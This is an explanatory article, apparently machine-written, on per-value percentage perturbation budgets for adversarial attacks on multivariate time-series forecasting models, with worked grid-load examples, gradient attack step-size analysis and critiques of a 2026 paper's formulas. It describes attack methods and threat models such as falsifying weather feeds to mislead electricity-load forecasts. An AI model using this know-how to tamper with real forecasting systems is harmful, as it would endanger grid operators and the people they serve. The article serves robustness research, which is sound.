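# Relative L-infinity perturbation budgets for multivariate time series, and whether they make attacks realistic

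## What a perturbation budget is, and what realism can mean

A multivariate time series records several quantities at the same regular intervals, such as a region's hourly electricity load, temperature and power exchange with its neighbours. Forecasting models use the recent past of these variables to predict what comes next. Grid operators schedule power stations using such forecasts, and similar models are used in finance, manufacturing and traffic management. An adversarial attack on a forecasting model alters its input slightly to make the forecast as wrong as possible. The perturbation budget is the limit on how far the attack may move each input value. When variables have different units, researchers often set that limit as a percentage of each value, for example 10%, and describe the resulting attacks as imperceptible or realistic. Whether that description is accurate depends on what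 the limit measures and on what "realistic" means, which varies between papers.

### Forecasting from overlapping windows

A multivariate time series with T time steps and D variables is a table of T rows and D columns, where v(t,d) is the value of variable d at time t. A forecasting model reads an input window of L consecutive rows at a time and predicts the H rows that follow. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) sets both L and H to 96. With hourly readings, that means four days of input and four days of forecast.

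The window then slides forward by one step, so consecutive windows share all their rows but one, and a reading from the middle of the record is used in 96 forecasts. Most earlier attacks computed a new perturbation for each window, so they could raise the noon reading in one window and lower it in the next. Su and colleagues rule this out by requiring temporal consistency, which means that an attack must change a past value identically in every window that contains it.

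Because the variables come in different units, most pipelines first standardise them by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the mean, whether the variable is measured in megawatts or degrees. The mean and standard deviation often come from the training data. However, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) attacks a CERN classifier that recomputes both for every window, so perturbing the readings also changes the mean and standard deviation used to standardise them.

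### White-box and transfer attacks

An attack adds a perturbation δ to the window x and feeds the model x + δ. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that produces the largest forecast error. For a neural network, the gradient of the error with respect to the input shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each entry would raise the error. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it targets.

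A transfer attack does not need the target model's gradients. The attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another, hoping it will mislead both. Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, trained a "student" network to imitate their target's outputs and attacked the student. This let them fool even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradients to exploit.

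The first attacks on multivariate forecasting used methods from image recognition. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, predicted one household's power consumption from seven variables, including voltage, current and three sub-meter readings, and used a single perturbation limit of 0.2 for all of them. A one-step attack raised the forecast error of three neural networks by between 11% and 19.9%, and an iterative attack raised it by between 21.7% and 25.9%. These increases, measured relative to the error on clean data, are called degradation percentages. They are averages, and the effect on a single hour can be much larger. The iterative attack lowered one hour's forecast from 2.10 kilowatts to 0.37.

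### One form for every budget

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change among all its entries:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δ(t,d)|, over all t and d.

Under an L-infinity limit of ε, each entry can change by at most ε. The limit does not restrict how many entries can change, and an attack will normally alter nearly all of them. *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (Alemany and Pissinou, 2020) incorrectly describes the L-infinity budget as a cap on the sum of all changes, which would be a far tighter constraint. A window of 96 steps and three variables has 288 entries, so the absolute changes can add up to 288ε under an L-infinity limit.

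This is also why small changes can do large damage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average absolute size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Real forecasting models are not linear, but longer windows and more variables still give an attacker more values to change.

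Once each entry has its own limit, nothing obliges the limits to be equal. Every budget in this subject fits one form:

|δ(t,d)| ≤ b(t,d), for every time t and variable d.

The budgets differ only in how they fill in b:

- **Absolute budget:** b(t,d) = ε, one fixed limit for every entry, in the units the model receives.
- **Relative budget:** b(t,d) = ε·|v(t,d)|, a fraction of the absolute value of the entry being changed. Su and colleagues use this form with ε = 0.1.
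- **Spread-scaled budget:** b(t,d) = ε·σ(d), where σ(d) is the standard deviation of variable d. Some versions use the variance or the range instead.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ASAT*, a method for training stock-market models on attacked data, reached the same general form by dividing each entry's change by its own scale before taking the norm. Equal limits confine the altered window to a cube around the original, and unequal limits confine it to a box with sides of different lengths. They based the scales on the age of each reading rather than its units. They assumed that recent readings may matter more to a forecast than old ones, so they made the box narrower towards the past.

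Standardisation links the absolute and spread-scaled forms. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of models that read stock-price charts as images, notes that a limit of ε on raw inputs becomes ε/σ once the inputs are standardised. Conversely, an absolute budget of ε on standardised inputs is a limit of ε·σ(d) in the original units, which is a spread-scaled budget. So "ε = 0.1" does not specify an attack unless the reader also knows whether the limit applies before or after standardisation. Relative budgets have no such constant conversion factor, because the limit is a fraction of the input value, and subtracting the mean changes that value.

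### Why images could use a single number

The absolute budget came from image recognition, where it had a clear rationale. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to changes too small for the sensor or file format to keep. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, the size of the image's smallest bit after the network converts pixel values to real numbers.

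Later budgets were much larger than the smallest bit but still used a single number for every input dimension. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) states the assumption behind the standard one-step attack, which is that the attack has the same strength at every input dimension. A limit of 8/255 on images scaled from 0 to 1 is still in use. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applied it to 120,000 attacked images and confirmed that none exceeded it. All pixels share one scale, so eight steps of brightness are the same amount in every pixel of every image.

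The variables in a multivariate time series can have different units, such as megawatts and degrees. For example, a small forecasting problem might have three variables, with a load of 920 MW, a temperature of 2 °C and a power exchange of −30 MW at a given hour. The minus sign marks the direction of flow.

| Variable | Value now | Mean | Standard deviation | 10% relative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
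| Load | 920 MW | 800 MW | 120 MW | 92 MW |
| Temperature | 2 °C | 10 °C | 8 °C | 0.2 °C |
| Power exchange | −30 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW | 3 MW |

An absolute budget of 5 on these raw values would let the load move by about half a percent and the temperature by 5 °C, more than twice its current reading. A relative budget avoids this mismatch of units by making each limit the same share of the variable's current value. At 10%, the attacker can set the load anywhere from 828 to 1,012 MW, the temperature from 1.8 to 2.2 °C, and the exchange from −33 to −27 MW. Whether these limits are equally modest in other respects depends on the kind of realism in question.

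### Three senses of "realistic"

The literature has no settled definition of a realistic attack. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of attacks on image classifiers, found that there was still no systematic framework for attack realism. The most careful attempt comes from malware research. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) ask which changes the attacker can make, what function the altered object must keep, whether it looks plausible on inspection, and whether it survives ordinary processing. These questions need some adapting for time series, because a falsified load reading has no function to preserve in the way that a malicious program must still run. That leaves three claims about realism, which authors tend to conflate.

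Realism can mean that **the change goes unnoticed**. Alemany and Pissinou, working with body-sensor data, infer from the small ε that the altered series "will appear visually identical". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that limits on a norm stand in for human perception and blur two situations. The change must be indistinguishable if the observer has the original, but if the observer sees only the altered version, it merely has to look like a real input. A grid operator with a single temperature feed is in the second situation, because a perturbation budget measures distance from an original that the operator never sees.

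Realism can also mean that **the process and its instruments could physically have produced the altered series**. A perturbation's size is of little help in judging this, because the relations between variables also matter. Fink and colleagues studied a classifier that reads two beam-loss monitors at the Large Hadron Collider. Both monitors respond to the same beam, so a plausible disturbance moves them together, with some independent electronic noise on top. A perturbation that drives them apart by more than that noise could be tiny and still not correspond to anything the beam does.

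The remaining claim, that **an attacker could make the change**, concerns access and timing. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) assumes an attacker who can falsify only the weather forecasts that a utility fetches from an outside service, and who has no access to the utility's load records or model. Temperature changes of at most 4 °F, computed on a substitute model, raised the error of three load-forecasting models from under 2% to between 9% and 13%. In the common form, this attacker has b(t,d) = 0 for every variable except temperature, and so cannot use the 92 MW that a relative budget allows on the load.

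Work on industrial control systems limits attackers by the sensors they can alter. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) caps the number of sensors an attacker manipulates and reports that attacks weaken as that number falls. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) assumes the attacker has k sensors or actuators and must fully control each one whose data the attack alters. An attacker's access to data can also be limited in time. According to *INTARG* (2026), which designs attacks for live data streams, most robustness studies of forecasting assume access to the full historical data.

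One of these claims can easily be true of an attack while another is false. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream pay-per-view boxing matches illegally and crop or re-film the picture to evade automatic copyright detection. The changes are obvious to every viewer, but the attack is real. In the three-variable example, someone who controls the weather feed could report −5 °C instead of 2 °C. The region does get that cold, and the attacker has the means, but anyone who looks outside may notice. A 3 MW change to the power exchange might go unnoticed, but an attacker with no access to that meter cannot make it. If the weather service rounds to whole degrees after the point of attack, a 0.2 °C change to the 2 °C reading is rounded away before it reaches the model.

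Su and colleagues justify their two constraints differently. They present the 10% limit as a condition of "magnitude imperceptibility", meaning that the change should go unnoticed. They require temporal consistency because they consider window-by-window perturbations "physically unrealizable". That obstacle has less to do with physics than with how data are stored. Each stored reading has one value, so an attacker who edits the record cannot give the same reading different values in different windows.

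## The case for limits proportional to each value

Su and colleagues defend the 10% rule as imperceptible, but the older argument for relative budgets is that they don't depend on units. A 5% change to an electricity load is the same change in kilowatts as in megawatts, whereas a change of 5 has no definite size until somebody chooses a unit, and that choice is often arbitrary. Supporters of relative budgets can therefore say that their limit describes the attack itself, while a limit in raw numbers partly reflects the choice of unit.

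### Share prices have no natural unit

The argument entered the forecasting literature through finance. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attacked neural networks that predict share prices. They reasoned that a share price is the price of an arbitrary quantity of the underlying asset. If a company splits each share in two, the price halves, yet every shareholder owns exactly as much as before. A $1 change is 1% of a $100 share and 2% of the same share after the split. Multiplying every price by a constant should therefore leave the size of an attack unchanged, so they divided each change by the price it alters:

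‖δ‖ₓ = √( Σ (δᵢ / xᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ is the i-th price in the input and δᵢ is the change to it. The formula is the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the proportional changes.

A limit on this norm caps the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate on a few prices or spread over many. A limit of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% to one price, 0.51% to each of ten prices, or 0.16% to each of a hundred. In general, n equal changes of size p have a norm of p√n. Their inputs contained 241 daily prices, so an attacker who changed them all equally under the 0.016 limit could move each by only about 0.1%.

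Dang-Nhu and colleagues report that an attack with a norm of 0.016 turned a profitable trading strategy into a losing one. The strategy buys the shares with the highest predicted gain over the next ten days and bets against those with the largest predicted loss. With ten shares on each side, it gained just under 1% per ten-day trade on clean S&P 500 prices. They designed the attack to reverse the model's ranking, so that the strategy would buy the shares about to do badly.

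The forecasts came from a model that generates many possible price paths and averages over them, so the attacker needs the gradient of a random average. Of the two ways tested to estimate this gradient, the better one writes each path as a smooth function of the input and some fixed random numbers. In a separate test of attacks meant to flip the model's buy and sell signals, this method succeeded in 16% more cases than the alternative at a norm of 0.1. In both the signal test and the trading test, the first successful attacks appeared at a norm of about 0.01.

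The assumed attacker is a trader who moves a price by buying and then selling. Smaller moves cost the trader less and attract less attention, so the relative norm is a rough measure of both expense and visibility. The experiment gave the attacker much more power than such a trader has. It allowed changes to all 241 past prices, almost a year of trading days, though a trader cannot change prices after the fact. The attack on the strategy also used the shares' actual future returns to choose its targets, which no trader knows. The result is therefore good evidence that the model is sensitive to small proportional changes, but much weaker evidence that anyone could exploit this in a market.

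The problem with units also arises outside finance. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, scaled their household electricity data to between 0 and 1. They scaled their hard-disk sensor data to between 0 and 255, following the company that publishes the data. A fixed limit of 0.1 would be 10% of the full range on the first scale and 0.04% on the second. Switching a dataset from the first scale to the second multiplies every value, and therefore every relative limit, by 255. This argument applies only to quantities with a meaningful zero, such as share prices and loads, and not to Celsius temperatures.

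### From a norm to a "convention"

In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) used the same norm and extended the idea to defences. One of their defences, randomised smoothing, averages the model's forecasts over many noisy copies of the input. Because the attack limit was relative, they made the noise relative too, replacing each value xᵢ with xᵢ(1 + ζᵢ), where ζᵢ is a random number with mean zero.

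Using relative noise with a relative norm allows a robustness guarantee proved for Euclidean changes to carry over, once each input is rescaled by its own value. If uᵢ = δᵢ/xᵢ is the proportional change to each value, the relative norm of δ is the Euclidean norm of u, and relative noise is ordinary noise added to u.

Yoon and colleagues also tried a different kind of attack, in which one false observation arrives at the end of the record:

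false value = (1 + ρ) × true value, with ρ > −1.

They varied the false value from a tenth of the true one to ten times it. A tenfold error is noticeable, and they did not claim otherwise. In this test, the proportional form is only a convenient way to describe the size of the error. They plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where half and double the true value are equally far from it. The undefended model's forecasts stayed close to the original forecasts when ρ was near zero and moved further from them as the error grew.

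Supporters can also argue that, for a positive quantity, a relative budget is almost the same as an absolute budget on its logarithm. A 10% rise adds 0.095 to the natural logarithm, and a 10% fall subtracts 0.105. Analysts who work with logarithms of prices, as many in finance do, already treat equal proportional changes as equal in size, and a relative budget measures an attack's changes the same way.

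The word "convention" comes from Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), who say in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* that they follow the two earlier papers in using relative noise. The convention was recent and had few independent sources, since Youngsuk Park is an author of both this paper and Yoon's. It also covered only the noise used in the defences. At their noise level of 0.1, a load of 920 MW would receive random changes with a standard deviation of 92 MW. This matches the scale of the 10% relative limit, but the noise is unbounded, and about a third of the changes would exceed 92 MW in either direction.

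For the attack in the same paper, which disturbs one series by altering a few others, Liu and colleagues instead set a single limit for every entry, equal to half the largest absolute value in the past observations. Within each of their datasets, all the series share a unit, such as road occupancy or page views, so a single limit does not mix units. In the three-variable example, where the largest value is the load of 920 MW, the same rule would allow every variable to change by 460, which is half of the load but also 460 °C for the temperature. Because the limit is relative to the scale of the whole window, a change of unit leaves its effect the same only if every series changes unit together.

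Su and colleagues' 10% rule keeps Dang-Nhu's division by the current value but replaces the Euclidean norm with the maximum.

### Why a maximum replaced the sum

Su and colleagues cite earlier work for their choice of norm and note that L-infinity is the most common option. There are also practical reasons to prefer it to a Euclidean limit. Changing each of 96 readings by 10% gives a relative Euclidean norm of 0.1 × √96, or 0.98. An attacker with a Euclidean limit of 0.98 could make those changes, but could also change one reading by 98% and leave the rest alone, cutting a load of 920 MW to about 18 MW. A 10% limit on each reading would prevent this. Liu and colleagues cap every entry in their attack for a similar reason, to avoid outlier detection.

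The change that a Euclidean limit allows per reading also depends on the length of the input window. A limit of 0.98, spread evenly, allows 20% per reading over 24 steps, 10% over 96 and 7.6% over 168. Adding variables also reduces the change allowed per reading, because all the variables share the same total. A 10% maximum allows up to 10% per reading in every case, so results from models with different windows are easier to compare.

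Limits proportional to each value also suit attacks that must alter each stored reading consistently across overlapping windows. Under a Euclidean limit, how far the attacker may move one reading depends on how much of the total the other readings in the window have used. The change to a reading that appears in 96 windows would have to fit within 96 such totals at once. Under a relative L-infinity limit, the bound on each reading depends only on its own value, so it is the same in every window. The attacker can enforce the limit by cutting each change back to its bound.

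These conveniences come with a much larger attack, whose norm of 0.98 is about 61 times the 0.016 that produced trading losses. If anything, the finance experiment suggests that 10% is far more than an attacker needs for share prices, so it cannot show that a 10% budget is small.

The electricity experiment in the same paper is a closer match. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked forecasts of household consumption that used 168 hourly readings to predict the next 24 hours, and they targeted the eighteenth hour. At a norm of 1.0, the attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test sequences. A perturbation of that norm, spread evenly, changes each reading by 7.7%, which is the same order of magnitude as the 10% rule and plainly a substantial change to a meter reading. Whether it would go unnoticed depends on how much the household's consumption normally varies.

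### The worst case to first order

A relative budget also determines which variables an attack exploits. Let g(t,d) be the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the value of variable d at time t. For small changes, the error rises by approximately the sum of g(t,d) × δ(t,d) over all entries. Because each entry has a separate limit, the attacker can move all of them to their limits at once, each in its harmful direction. With limits of ε|v(t,d)|, the result is:

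largest increase in error ≈ ε × Σ |v(t,d)| × |g(t,d)|.

When every limit is equal, the corresponding formula for a linear model is Goodfellow's εmn, which includes the gradients but not the size of each value.

In the three-variable example, suppose the error rises by 0.01 for each extra megawatt of load, falls by 0.5 for each extra degree, and rises by 0.02 for each extra megawatt of power exchange. The table compares a 10% relative budget with an absolute limit of 1 on the raw values.

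| Variable | Gradient | 10% limit | Added error | Absolute limit | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load, 920 MW | 0.01 per MW | 92 MW | 0.92 | 1 MW | 0.01 |
| Temperature, 2 °C | −0.5 per °C | 0.2 °C | 0.10 | 1 °C | 0.50 |
| Power exchange, −30 MW | 0.02 per MW | 3 MW | 0.06 | 1 MW | 0.02 |
| **Total** | | | **1.08** | | **0.53** |

The load accounts for 85% of the damage under the relative budget, while temperature accounts for 94% under the absolute limit, even though the model and its gradients are the same. A researcher who used the relative budget would therefore advise the grid operator to protect the load meter, while one who used the absolute limit would advise protecting the weather feed.

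Supporters of relative budgets can argue that a change of units shouldn't change the attack. If the operator starts recording load in kilowatts, the value becomes 920,000 and the gradient falls to 0.00001 per kilowatt. Their product is still 9.2, so the load still contributes 0.92 under the relative budget. An absolute limit of 1 now means one kilowatt, so the load's contribution falls from 0.01 to 0.00001, even though the grid and the forecast haven't changed.

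In the same example, limiting the maximum relative change weakens the attack because it stops the attacker from concentrating on the load, the most influential variable. Changing all three values by 10% gives a relative Euclidean norm of 0.1 × √3, or about 0.17. Under a Euclidean limit of that size, the best attack changes the load by about 17%, or 158 MW, and the other two values by less than 2% each. This adds an error of 1.61, compared with 1.08 when all three values change by 10%.

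All these figures assume that the gradients stay roughly constant within the limits. This is plausible for a temperature change of 0.2 °C but less safe for a load change of 92 MW, over which a neural network's gradients may change considerably. A relative budget allows the largest changes to variables with large values, so the assumption is probably least reliable for the variable that dominates the total.

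Numerical mathematicians derived the same formula while studying rounding error. A computer that stores a number in standard double precision rounds it by at most about one part in 10¹⁶ of its size, so larger numbers can have larger rounding errors. Componentwise perturbation analysis, which Robert Skeel and Nicholas Higham helped to develop, therefore lets every entry of the data change by up to a fixed fraction ε of its size and estimates how much the result can change. For a calculation with a single output, the largest change is, to first order, ε times the sum of |value| × |gradient|. Dividing this by ε and by the size of the output gives a condition number, a standard measure of how sensitive a calculation is. Multiplying one equation in a linear system by a constant does not change Skeel's condition number for the system, much as switching to kilowatts does not affect the relative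 budget.

The parallel with rounding error shows that the relative budget is a well-understood way to measure sensitivity, but it gives less support to the claim that attacks have this form. Rounding errors are roughly proportional to the numbers being rounded because of how computers store them. An attacker's changes don't tend to be proportional to the readings unless the attacker rescales them, for example by tampering with a meter's calibration factor.

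### How common relative limits are

Recent attack papers use relative limits less than this history might suggest. Of six papers on attacks against forecasting models that appeared between May 2025 and June 2026, only the one by Su and colleagues clearly limits each change to a fraction of the value it alters. The other five have varied aims:

- *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) tests large pretrained forecasting models.
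- Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, try to steer forecasts towards a chosen target.
- *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) is about detecting attacks on energy forecasts.
- *INTARG* attacks live data streams at selected moments.
- *MorphStrata* (2026) proposes a defence that answers each request with a model drawn from a changing pool.

| Paper | Limit on each change | Type |
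|---|---|---|
| *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* | ε times the variance of the input, with a cap on the share of time steps altered | Spread-scaled |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.25 on normalised series | Absolute, after scaling |
| *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* | "Perturbation scale" of 0.2 | Unclear |
| Su and colleagues | 10% of the absolute value | Relative |
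| *INTARG* | 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 on inputs scaled to 0–1 | Absolute, after scaling |
| *MorphStrata* | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 | Absolute |

Six papers found through keyword searches are too few to estimate how common per-value limits are across the field. A "perturbation scale" of 0.2 could also be a fraction of each value, which would make the count of per-value limits two in six. Still, the sample doesn't support the idea that per-value limits are standard practice, since fixed limits are the most common kind in it.

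Percentages are easier to find in the attackers' goals than in their limits on the input. Feng and colleagues try to push each forecast towards the true value plus 10% of its magnitude, but they limit changes to the input to a fixed 0.25. Dang-Nhu and colleagues aim for electricity forecasts 50% above or below the original, and Liu and colleagues for forecasts of half or double the original. These percentages describe how far the attacker wants the output to move, not how far the input may change, so a reader who sees "10%" in the description of an attack needs to check which of the two it refers to.

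The fixed limits in the table also depend less on the choice of units than they appear to. *INTARG* scales the data using the minimum and maximum of an initial stretch, so a limit of 0.10 is 10% of the range over that stretch. If the operator switches from megawatts to kilowatts, the range and the limit in raw units both become a thousand times larger. The arbitrariness of units is therefore a strong objection to one fixed limit on raw data, but it is no reason to prefer a fraction of the current value to a fraction of the variable's range, because both scale with the unit.

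## How step sizes and iteration counts follow from the budget

Within any perturbation budget, the attacker must also choose a starting point, a step size and a number of steps, which determine how much of the budget the attack uses. When Su and colleagues attacked the forecasting network TimesNet under the same 10% limit, one standard attack raised its error by 86%, while another, usually considered stronger, raised it by only 60%. Most of that gap probably comes from the step size.

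### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images, computes the gradient g of the forecast error once. It then moves every entry by the full limit in whichever direction raises the error:

δ = ε × sign(g).

The sign function is +1 for a positive gradient, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a gradient of zero. If the gradients were constant throughout the budget, no attack within it could do more damage than moving each value by its full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the gradients change, a move that raises the error at first may lower it as it continues.

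The basic iterative method (BIM), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, therefore takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(g)).

The clip function sets any entry that has passed its limit back to that limit. BIM takes about K times as much computation as FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each of its K steps. To avoid this extra computation, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, trained a separate network to produce perturbations for time-series classifiers without computing gradients during the attack.

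An attack that always starts from the clean input can also get stuck at a point where no small step raises the error, even if another point within the budget would raise it more. Projected gradient descent (PGD), by Madry and colleagues, uses the same update as BIM but starts from a random point within the budget.

The momentum method MI-FGSM, by Dong and colleagues, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

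m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁, then δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(m)).

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the gradients, and the decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. Suppose an entry's gradient is positive for five iterations and then slightly negative for one. BIM would take a step back, while MI-FGSM would usually keep moving in the same direction. Dong and colleagues designed MI-FGSM to improve transfer attacks, because a steadier direction depends less on the peculiarities of one model.

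### The same attacks with a relative budget

These rules assume a single limit ε for every entry. To adapt them to a relative budget, the attacker can measure each change as a share of its own limit:

u(t,d) = δ(t,d) / (ε|v(t,d)|).

Every u lies between −1 and 1, whatever the variable's unit. A value of zero has a limit of zero, so the attack leaves it alone. For all other values, ε|v| is positive, so the error's gradient with respect to u has the same sign as its gradient with respect to the value itself. The attacks therefore keep their form, with a step of s = α/ε:

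| Attack | Starting point | Update |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | u = 0 | u = sign(g), once |
| BIM | u = 0 | u ← clip(u + s × sign(g)), K times |
| PGD | u random between −1 and 1 | Same as BIM |
| MI-FGSM | u = 0 | u ← clip(u + s × sign(m)), K times |

A step of s in u is a step of α|v| in the original units, so each value moves in proportion to its own limit. With α = 0.01, each step in the three-variable example changes the 920 MW load by 9.2 MW, the 2 °C temperature by 0.02 °C and the −30 MW power exchange by 0.3 MW. Under the gradients assumed earlier, ten steps take the three values to 1,012 MW, 1.8 °C and −27 MW. FGSM reaches the same point in one step, so the two attacks differ only if some gradient changes sign during the ten steps.

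Momentum can make an attack depend on the data's units even when the budget is relative. The sum ‖g‖₁, which sets each iteration's weight in the running total, adds gradients per megawatt to gradients per degree. Recording load in kilowatts would change those weights, and could change the sign of the total for an entry whose gradients differ in sign between iterations. Taking the gradients with respect to u before adding them up removes this dependence.

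### The settings behind the 10% results

Su and colleagues set a budget of ε = 0.1, K = 10 iterations and a step size of α = ε/K = 0.01, with a decay factor of 1.0, so past gradients never lose weight. They attacked four forecasting networks (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer) on three public datasets, ETT (electricity transformers), Electricity (electricity consumption) and Traffic (road occupancy).

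In another test of one network, SegRNN, on ETT, every attack did more damage as ε rose from 0.05 to 0.20 in increments of 0.05. The step size must have grown with the budget, because ten steps of 0.01 from a clean start can change a value by at most 10%.

A second test used 1, 5, 10 and 15 iterations. The paper's own attack, which sums gradients over overlapping windows, was close to its peak after one iteration. This again implies that α was equal to ε/K, since a single step of 0.01 would have used only a tenth of the budget. Fifteen steps of 0.0067 cover the same distance as one step of 0.1, so the test shows how much the attack gains from recomputing the gradient more often, which seems to be little, but not whether it would gain from a larger total step length.

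### The printed update reverses steps for negative values

For a relative budget, each step should be α|v| in the direction of the gradient. The update that Su and colleagues print for their own attack multiplies by v instead:

change ← clip(change + α × sign(m) × v, ε × v).

The two versions are the same for positive values. For negative values, the printed version moves in the wrong direction and lowers the error. In the three-variable example, it would move the power exchange from −30 MW towards −33 MW instead of −27 MW, so the added error would be 0.96 instead of 1.08.

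The clip has a related problem. For the exchange, ε × v is −3 MW, so the upper bound on the change (−3 MW) is below the lower bound (+3 MW). The clip functions in NumPy and PyTorch return the upper bound in this case, so code that followed the formula literally would set the change to −3 MW at every iteration, whatever the gradient.

How much this matters depends on how many of the attacked values are negative. Electricity consumption and road occupancy are never negative in their original units, and only some of the ETT readings are. But the reported errors suggest that the data were standardised, which makes every below-average value negative. The average squared error on clean Traffic data is 0.57, and if that were in the original units, where occupancy runs from 0 to 1, a typical forecast would be wrong by about three quarters of the full scale.

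After standardisation, every reading below its variable's mean is negative. The three example values become 1 for load, −1 for temperature and −0.5 for the exchange, so two of the three steps would go in the wrong direction. A 10% limit on the standardised values allows changes of 12 MW, 0.8 °C and 3 MW. The correct attack would add 0.58 to the error, while the attack as printed would reduce it by 0.34.

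Su and colleagues link to no code for the attack, so it is unclear whether this problem affected their results. Indirect evidence suggests that it is only a slip in the write-up. Their attack raised the error of all four networks on all three datasets, which would be surprising if about half of its steps went the wrong way.

The paper's printed version of MI-FGSM also contains an error. It takes each step before adding the latest gradient to the running total, which starts at zero. The first of the ten steps would therefore do nothing, and no value could move by more than 9%. But on Traffic, MI-FGSM did exactly as much damage as FGSM, which uses the full 10%, so the code evidently differs from the printed formulas.

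### What a random start costs

With α = ε/K, the K steps add up to ε, so an attack that starts from the clean input reaches the limit only at entries whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With ten steps, one step in the opposite direction leaves an entry at 80% of its limit, two leave it at 60%, and five leave it where it began. Baronov and colleagues note that entries attacked in this way end at several levels, not only at the limits. They allow step sizes from ε/K to ε, so Su and colleagues' choice of ε/K is the smallest in that range.

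*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* also uses ten steps of ε/10, but its version of PGD starts from the clean input. With a random start, the same step size is too small. Suppose an entry's gradient is positive throughout, so the attack should take u to 1. Ten steps of 0.1 are enough if u starts at 0 or above, but if it starts at −0.4, they take it only to 0.6.

When the starting points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, half of the entries start at zero or above and reach the limit. The other half end up spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The average over all entries is

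½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.

PGD with these settings therefore uses only 75% of the budget on average, even when the gradients point the same way throughout. BIM, starting from zero, would use all of it. This calculation is not in Su and colleagues' paper, and it assumes that they drew each starting point uniformly within that entry's own limit. It does, however, come close to the results they report:

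| Test | Error increase, BIM | Error increase, PGD | PGD ÷ BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT, average of four networks | 6.3% | 4.6% | 0.73 |
| Electricity, average of four networks | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.72 |
| Traffic, TimesNet, without temporal consistency | 85.88% | 59.57% | 0.69 |

The ratios are slightly below 0.75, as expected for squared errors. If a forecast is wrong by e and the attack shifts it by a further r, the squared error rises by 2er + r². Reducing the shift to 75% reduces the 2er part to 75% but the r² part to 56%. For a linear model, the ratio should therefore lie between 0.56 and 0.75, and nearer 0.56 when the attack increases the error a lot. Consistent with this, the largest attack in the table has the lowest ratio.

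The ratios behind these averages vary by network. On Electricity, the ratio is 0.73 for FreTS and 0.74 for SegRNN, but 0.59 for TimesNet and 0.90 for iTransformer. BIM and FGSM gave almost the same result only for FreTS and SegRNN, which suggests that the gradients of these two networks rarely changed sign. For the other two, sign changes probably affected the outcome as well. On Traffic with temporal consistency, three of the four ratios are between 0.74 and 0.76. The exception is SegRNN, whose error rose by 0.3% under BIM and fell by 0.8% under PGD.

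Transfer attacks give further evidence that PGD's perturbations are too small. Averaged over all pairs of different networks, PGD did 74% as much damage as BIM on ETT and 73% as much on Electricity, so PGD was also weaker against models whose gradients the attacker never used.

Restarting PGD from several random points and keeping the worst result would do little to close the gap. An ETT window has 96 steps and seven variables, or 672 entries. If all entries matter equally, the average share of the budget used would vary between restarts with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, so nearly every restart would use between 72% and 78%.

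A larger step size closes the gap. If the total travel is c times the limit, with c between 0 and 2, the average share of the budget used is c − c²/4. Travel of 1.5ε uses 94% of the budget, and travel of 2ε uses all of it because an entry can cross from one limit to the other. With ten iterations, α should therefore be at least 0.02 instead of 0.01.

Su and colleagues describe PGD as stronger and more reliable than BIM, which is the usual view, but in their white-box tests with temporal consistency, PGD did less damage than BIM in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. The comparison therefore puts PGD at a disadvantage, though correcting it would not change which attack ranks first. On ETT, their own attack raised the error by an average of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for BIM.

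### Why FGSM and BIM tie on Traffic

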